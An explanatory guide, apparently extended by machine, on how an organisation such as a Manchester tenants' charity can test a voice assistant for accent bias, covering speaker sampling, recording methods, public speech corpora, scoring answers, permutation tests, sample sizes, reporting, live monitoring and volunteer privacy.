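Suppose a tenants' advice charity in Manchester wants to put a voice assistant on its phone line. The charity can't inspect the model, but it can call the assistant and record what happens.

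### State the harm

The charity could test a claim that names two groups and an outcome somebody can count, such as "Callers with Nigerian accents learn the deadline for getting a deposit back less often than callers with southern English accents who ask the same question." The question "Is the assistant biased?" is too vague to test. The charity should also decide in advance how large a gap would matter, say 10 percentage points, because people may be tempted to call any gap small once they have seen it.

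The charity then has to decide whether testers should all say the same words. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* that giving everybody the same words isolates the effect of the voice, but can misjudge how a system treats people who use different words and grammar in real life. The charity needs scripted requests to find out whether accent matters, but it also has to test requests in callers' own words to find out how well the line will serve them.

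### Choose accents and communities

The test should cover the accents of the people who will use the line, rather than whichever accents are easiest to find recordings of. The charity chooses Nigerian, Polish, Mancunian and southern English accents, with southern English as the comparison. It will learn more from four accents with 40 speakers each than from 16 accents with ten each.

Broad labels can group different accents together. Herron and colleagues give the example of a collection whose "Asian" category combines speakers from South and East Asia. A short questionnaire about each speaker's background works better than a broad label. For *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (2023), Sanabria, Bogoychev and colleagues asked people which languages they had learned before the age of five, when they started English, where they had lived for more than three years, and how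 they would describe their own accent.

The groups should also be similar in age, gender and anything else that might affect the results. In Fair-Speech, the American collection described earlier, recognisers made about twice as many errors with men as with women, but the men were far more likely to be Black. When Herron and colleagues compared men and women who matched on everything else the collection recorded, the overall difference disappeared.

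Comparing age groups can help reveal an unbalanced sample. Voices change little in middle age, so a recogniser should do about equally well with speakers aged 35 and 50. If it doesn't, the two age groups probably differ in some other way, and the accent groups may too.

The charity should pay people from each community to help write the requests and decide what counts as a good answer. They may know, for instance, that many tenants say "bond" or "caution money" to mean a deposit.

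### Make the recordings

The charity can ask one performer to put on every accent, record many real speakers, or clone voices. With each method, something other than accent could explain a difference in the results.

| Source | What stays the same | What can look like an effect of accent |
|---|---|---|
| One performer | Voice, words and microphone | Poor or exaggerated imitation, or a change of manner |
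| Many real speakers | Words, if everyone uses a script | Individual voices, reading skill, microphones and background noise |
| Cloned voices | Words and recording conditions | The individuals cloned, synthesis faults, or an accent that the cloning weakened |

A performer may not hold an accent steadily. *Beyond Word Error Rate* split recordings into four-second pieces and used software to label the accent of each. For a reader who mixed accents on purpose, the label changed between neighbouring pieces 28 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for speakers who each kept to one accent. A tester could use the same method to check a performer, but not on whispered speech, because the software labelled almost all of it US English.

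Before testing an assistant with cloned voices, researchers should ask people from each community to listen to the clones and say where the speaker seems to come from. Cloning tends to shift a voice towards the majority accent, and software checks can miss this. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues used software to confirm that their clones sounded about equally natural in every accent and that a separate recogniser transcribed them about equally well, with 10.8 to 11.5 percent of words wrong. A clone that had lost its accent would easily pass both checks.

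A test that compares fast talkers in one group with slow talkers in another may partly measure pace. Wei and colleagues repeated their multiple-choice test with clones of real speakers and found much the same pattern as with ready-made synthetic voices. They also changed the clones' speed and loudness, and speed affected the models' answers more.

Recordings of many real speakers are the best choice for the charity's main test, because the charity wants to know about real callers. Voice clones are a useful supplement, because a gap that appears with both kinds of recording is hard to attribute to synthesis faults or microphones.

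Each volunteer calls the assistant from their own phone and makes ten scripted requests and two in their own words. They read each scripted request silently from a card, then put the card down before speaking, because reading aloud can mask an accent. Someone then transcribes what each volunteer said, so that a speaker's slip isn't counted as the assistant's mistake.

#### What the public collections offer

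Existing recordings are useful for a pilot. Researchers use four collections particularly often.

| Collection | Speakers | Speech | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Accent Archive | More than 2,000, from many first languages | One 69-word paragraph, read once | One short text; some misreadings |
| L2-ARCTIC | 24, four for each of six first languages | About 1,100 sentences each | Few speakers; odd sentences; no commercial use |
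| Edinburgh corpus | About 120, with 51 first languages | Almost 40 hours of conversation | About three speakers per accent |
| Common Voice | A very large number of volunteers | Short sentences, read aloud | Imprecise accent labels; often used for training |

Every speaker in the *Speech Accent Archive* (Weinberger, 2015) reads the same paragraph, which begins "Please call Stella" and uses common words that cover nearly all the sounds of English. Speakers also answer seven questions, including where they were born and how long they have lived in an English-speaking country. Many stumble over or misread the text. McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, suspects that an earlier study overstated Whisper's errors because it compared Whisper's transcripts with the printed paragraph instead of with what people said.

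L2-ARCTIC has far more speech from each person. According to Texas A&M University's documentation, annotators also went through 3,599 recordings sound by sound and marked 14,098 substituted sounds, so a tester can check whether a recogniser's errors coincide with particular pronunciations. But the sentences come from old books, with names like "Whittemore" and expressions like "by golly". McGuire picked 100 sentences made up only of common words. The collection also includes 26 minutes of unscripted speech, in which 22 of the speakers retell a picture story.

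The Edinburgh corpus has the most natural speech of the four, because friends recorded their own video calls. The software put both voices on one channel, so Sanabria and colleagues could calculate only one error rate per conversation. They therefore compared accents using only calls in which both friends spoke the same variety. Each speaker also read the "Stella" paragraph. The corpus's licence allows commercial use.

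Common Voice has the most speakers, but they describe their accents however they like. Developers also use it to train recognisers, including one of the three that Herron and colleagues tested, and a recogniser may do unusually well on recordings it was trained on.

Public recordings have a similar problem, because a model may have trained on them. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025) reports that Whisper got 3.6 percent of words wrong on a public set of read speech and did worse on telephone calls from two parts of Scotland. The paper notes that Whisper may have trained on the public set. The calls also contained dialect, specialist vocabulary and poor sound, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from accent. None of the four collections consists of requests to an assistant, so the charity has another reason to make its own recordings and keep them private.

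### Run the assistant

Assistants change often, so the charity should note the product, version and date, and play the recordings in random order, mixing the accents. If it played all the Polish recordings on Monday and all the southern English ones on Thursday, an update on Wednesday could look like bias. It should start a new conversation for each request, with memory and location turned off. Answers vary by chance, so the charity plays every recording three times.

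If the assistant also accepts typed requests, the charity can find out where a difference starts by submitting each request in three forms:

1. the recording
2. the assistant's own transcript of the recording, typed in
3. a correct transcript, typed in

If Nigerian callers get worse answers in the first two forms but not the third, recognition errors are the likely cause. If they get worse answers only from the recordings, something in the voice probably changed the response, though a speech language model can also misrecognize a word without the error appearing in its transcript. A gap in all three forms would point to differences in wording rather than accent, because typed text has no accent. Those differences should occur only with the requests in callers' own words.

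### Measure recognition, answers and scores

Word error rate is a reasonable start for testing recognition, but the charity should separately score the words that are important to a tenant, which are amounts, dates, names and "not". In a test of the smallest Whisper model, *PAREDA* reports an average error rate of 45.8 percent for 54 technical terms and 7.6 percent for grammatical words. Those averages give each distinct word equal weight. Counting every appearance equally gives 30 and 6 percent.

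Answer quality is harder to measure. In a study by Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues, an AI judge rated about 70 percent of the low-scoring answers as lacking specific or practical guidance. This suggests marking answers against a checklist instead of asking whether they are "helpful". A housing adviser could list what a good answer about deposits must contain, such as the deadline, the free dispute service and what to do if the landlord doesn't reply. Two people then mark each answer without knowing who asked the question. They should also record refusals, since refusing to answer is different from answering vaguely. *VIBE* found only small differences in refusals across accents and genders.

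If the software scores speakers, the charity should compare content and delivery scores separately, and check any gap in delivery scores against how well human listeners understand the same recordings. The charity should also report what share of each group would pass. Suppose the pass mark is 5 out of 7, one accent averages 5.0 and another 4.8, and scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Then 50 percent of the first group would pass but only 42 percent of the second, even though their averages differ by just 0.2 points.

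### Measure the accents it produces

Testing the accents the assistant speaks in requires a separate set of requests. For example, a company that makes a storytelling app could ask the assistant for a bedtime story, directions to a station and an explanation of how rain forms, each in five accents and in the default voice. It could phrase each request in several ways, because a refusal may depend on the wording.

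At least 20 people from each accent community then judge the results. They should differ in age and home town, since someone from Lagos may judge an accent differently from someone from Kano. The company mixes the assistant's speech with recordings of real speakers without telling the listeners which is which. If listeners give real speakers from their own city only 4 out of 5 for authenticity, an assistant that scores 3.8 is doing well.

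| Quality | How to test it | State of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Listeners say where the speaker seems to come from, then rate the accent | Listener ratings are well established; software is unreliable for single recordings |
| Exaggeration | Listeners compare the accent's strength with that of people they know | No validated scale |
| Added stereotypes | Readers see only the transcript and guess which accent the user requested | No validated scale, but correct guesses are easy to count |
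| Unasked switching | Listeners mark the moment an accent changes | Software can suggest places to check |
| Unequal refusal | Testers count refusals of otherwise identical requests | Clear refusals are easy to count; partial ones need judgement |

Software can't yet replace human listeners in judging accents. Huang and colleagues compared people's ratings of accent similarity with those of a program built for the purpose. When the ratings were averaged for each synthesis system, the correlation was 0.81, where 1 is perfect, but for individual recordings it was only 0.31. The program could help a company choose between two synthesisers, but it couldn't reliably tell whether a particular recording sounded Scottish.

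Exaggeration is hard to measure because some real people have very strong accents. For reference, an actor can record the same text twice, once normally and once as a deliberate caricature. If listeners give both recordings similar ratings on the company's exaggeration scale, the scale isn't working. The company should ask separately whether listeners would mind hearing the voice on a telephone line, because an accent can be accurate and still sound like mockery, or be clumsy and may only sound odd.

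The transcript check builds on OpenAI's 2025 rule that only the accent should change. If the assistant follows that rule, readers who try to identify which of five accents a transcript came from should be right about 20 percent of the time, the same as by chance. If they are right 45 percent of the time, the wording reveals the accent, and readers can mark which words do so. They should also note missing information, such as Everest's height in the "brave sherpas" answer.

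To test whether the assistant switches accents without being asked, the company holds ten-turn conversations in which the user mentions places such as Nepal or Jamaica but never requests an accent. It repeats them with users who have different accents, and with neutral topics for comparison. The four-second method from *Beyond Word Error Rate* could find possible switches. But its labels changed 4 percent of the time even when speakers kept one accent, so people have to listen to the passages it flags.

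Refusals need at least three categories, because an assistant may agree to use a Mexican accent and then keep speaking in its usual voice. A company that counts only explicit refusals would record this as a success.

Average ratings can hide disagreement. If 14 of 20 listeners give a voice 5 out of 5 and the other six give it 1 because they hear mockery, the average is a respectable 3.8. The company should publish the spread of ratings and what the six objected to.

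### Analyse by speaker

Suppose a tester plays an assistant 400 sentences from one Polish speaker and the same 400 from one southern English speaker. The assistant transcribes 240 of the Polish speaker's sentences perfectly (60 percent) and 280 of the English speaker's (70 percent). A standard test that treats the 800 recordings as independent gives p = 0.003, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in 1,000.

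The calculation shows that the assistant does worse with this Polish speaker than with this English speaker. It provides almost no evidence about Polish accents, because only one person with a Polish accent was tested. Results also vary among people with the same accent. If their results have a standard deviation of 10 points, two southern English speakers chosen at random would differ by at least 10 points about half the time. Recording 4,000 sentences from each person would make the p-value far smaller without improving the evidence about accents.

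Such differences between individuals are common. In McGuire's test of five recognisers on L2-ARCTIC, the recognisers wrongly transcribed 18.1 percent of the words spoken by the two Vietnamese men and 10.5 percent of those spoken by the two Vietnamese women. (His measure resembles word error rate but can't exceed 100 percent.) This gap is larger than the gap between the average Hindi and Chinese speakers, and it could easily come from one man with an unusual voice. Across all 24 speakers, there was no reliable difference between men and women.

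#### The permutation test

The remedy is to calculate one score per speaker and compare the speakers. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) does this with Welch's t-test, which compares two averages and allows one group to vary more than the other. A permutation test makes fewer assumptions and is easier to explain:

1. Calculate each speaker's average, so that a talkative person doesn't count for more.
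2. Average the speakers in each accent group and find the gap between the groups.
3. Shuffle the accent labels among the speakers, keeping the groups the same size, and find the gap again.
4. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times and count how often the gap is at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

p = (shuffles with a gap at least as large + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1)

With few speakers, a tester can instead try every possible way of dividing them into two groups. Suppose the assistant handles 92, 88, 85 and 79 percent of requests correctly for four southern English speakers, and 84, 80, 74 and 70 percent for four Polish speakers. The averages are 86 and 77 percent, a gap of nine points. There are 70 ways to divide the eight speakers into two labelled groups of four, and eight of them give a gap of nine points or more in either direction. The p-value is 8/70, or about 0.11,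 so the gap could well be due to chance.

In the example with 400 sentences each, there are only two arrangements, and both give a gap of 10 points, so the p-value is 1. The lowest possible p-value is 0.10 with three speakers per group and 0.03 with four. This limits what L2-ARCTIC can show about any two first languages, however many sentences a tester uses.

Shuffling can show that two groups differ, but not why. If the Polish volunteers are older or have worse telephones, the test will pick up those differences too.

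#### How many speakers

Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number of speakers needed in each group. With the usual choices (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap), it comes to about:

n = 15.7 × (standard deviation between speakers / smallest gap that matters)²

With a standard deviation of 15 points, the charity would need about 35 speakers per accent to detect a gap of 10 points. Herron and colleagues describe this as a one-sided test, which looks for a gap in only one direction, but that would need only 28 speakers per accent, and 35 is the correct number for a test in both directions. To detect a gap of five points, the charity would need about 140 speakers per accent. Its 40 are enough to detect the 10-point gap it decided would matter, if the standard deviation among its callers is also about 15 points.

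Herron and colleagues also suggest removing speakers with extreme results, since one unusual person can distort the results of a small group. This is risky in a fairness test because a speaker the assistant hardly understands may be the one it harms most. The charity should report the results with and without these speakers, and check whether they come mainly from one group.

#### Many comparisons

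A tester who makes 60 comparisons should expect about three to have p-values below 0.05 even if accent has no effect. The simplest protection is to choose one main comparison in advance, as the charity did when it wrote down the harm.

For the rest, *VIBE* used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit:

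limit = 0.05 × rank / number of comparisons

Suppose the five smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.041 and 0.049, and the rest are above 0.2. The limits for the first five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. The tester finds the largest p-value within its limit, here 0.012, and reports that difference and every difference with a smaller p-value. Without the correction, the tester would have reported all five.

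### Report the result

The charity should publish each group's results as well as the gap between groups, since the gap can shrink because the assistant got worse for everyone. It should also say how it recruited people, how many recordings it discarded from each group, and how many comparisons it made. Herron and colleagues, for example, discard noisy recordings, which makes sense for isolating accent but can exclude the callers with the cheapest telephones.

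A test can find "no significant difference" even when the assistant is unfair. Suppose Nigerian callers learned the deadline 4 percentage points less often, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3 points more often to 11 points less often. That range includes both no gap and a gap bigger than the charity's limit, so the test was too small to show whether the assistant is fair.

### Watch the assistant after release

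A good result applies only to the version the charity tested. The easiest way to keep checking is to play the same recordings to the assistant after every update. This needs no information about real callers. The recordings must stay private, or they may end up in the training data.

Tests on fixed recordings will miss new problems, so the charity should also monitor live calls. It could run software that guesses each caller's accent, but this would label people by probable origin without asking them, and the labels would often be wrong. Somebody could also later use them for another purpose. European data protection law gives extra protection to data that reveal ethnic origin, and Herron and colleagues note that some countries forbid the analysis of ethnic minorities, citing a French law of 1978.

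The charity can learn a lot without such labels by counting how often callers repeat themselves, correct the assistant, ask for a person or hang up early. It should look at the worst-served callers as well as the average. If 5 percent of callers have to repeat themselves four times after an update, up from 2 percent, the average may hardly change. Staff can then ask some of those callers whether they would let somebody listen to the recording.

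Herron and colleagues describe how researchers have also found badly served groups without demographic labels, by using software to find features that go with high error rates. This could reveal a problem nobody thought to test for. However, a cluster of similar voices may in effect be an ethnic group, even if it isn't labelled as one, so the method needs the same safeguards as explicit labels.

Live figures can also improve if the worst-served callers give up, because the remaining calls go more smoothly. Half of the people in Liang and Wassink's survey said they stopped using a system that didn't recognise them. The charity should therefore check whether fewer people from some neighbourhoods or community organisations are getting in touch.

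#### The privacy of test speakers

Volunteers need to know who will hear their recordings, whether the assistant's provider will keep them or use them for training, and how to withdraw. In the Edinburgh project, speakers used identity codes instead of names, and the researchers checked that nobody had disclosed sensitive information. Speakers signed the consent form at the end, when they knew what they had said.

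Consent to one use doesn't automatically cover another. *VIBE* acknowledges that the L2-ARCTIC speakers agreed to speech research but not explicitly to tests of bias. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues cloned voices from the Edinburgh corpus, which has a very permissive licence, but the licence doesn't show that the speakers expected their voices to be used to say new things, such as asking for a pay rise. New projects should ask for consent to cloning separately and let people refuse it and still take part.

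### A proposal for health care

In medicine, an average can hide a dangerous failure. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, published online in October, proposes testing the whole path from what a patient says to what the patient then does. It has six parts:

- recognising medically important speech
- preserving the meaning the patient intended
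- giving advice that fits local medical care
- noticing danger and reaching a human who can help
- making sure the patient understands the spoken answer and can act on it
- governance, which applies to all the others

The main difference from an ordinary scorecard is that good results elsewhere can't offset certain failures, which clinicians designate as critical in advance. In Hussein's hypothetical example, an assistant that checks on Somali-speaking patients after surgery performs well on average but misses a warning sign. That failure alone could stop the hospital from using it.

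Hussein calls the framework an untested proposal, and nobody has shown that it would make patients safer. It sets no universal thresholds, so two hospitals could reach different decisions about the same assistant. Even if an assistant misses no warning signs in 100 independent cases, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 cases without a failure, so a hospital that wants the same assurance for each accent needs about 300 such cases per accent.

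*How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* recommends requiring stronger evidence for riskier uses. Voice agents that recommend treatment should go through randomised trials, while usability tests may be enough for those that book appointments. The paper also recommends testing across diverse populations and monitoring after release. But an appointment line can also do harm if it mishears a patient's name so often that she gives up trying to see a doctor.
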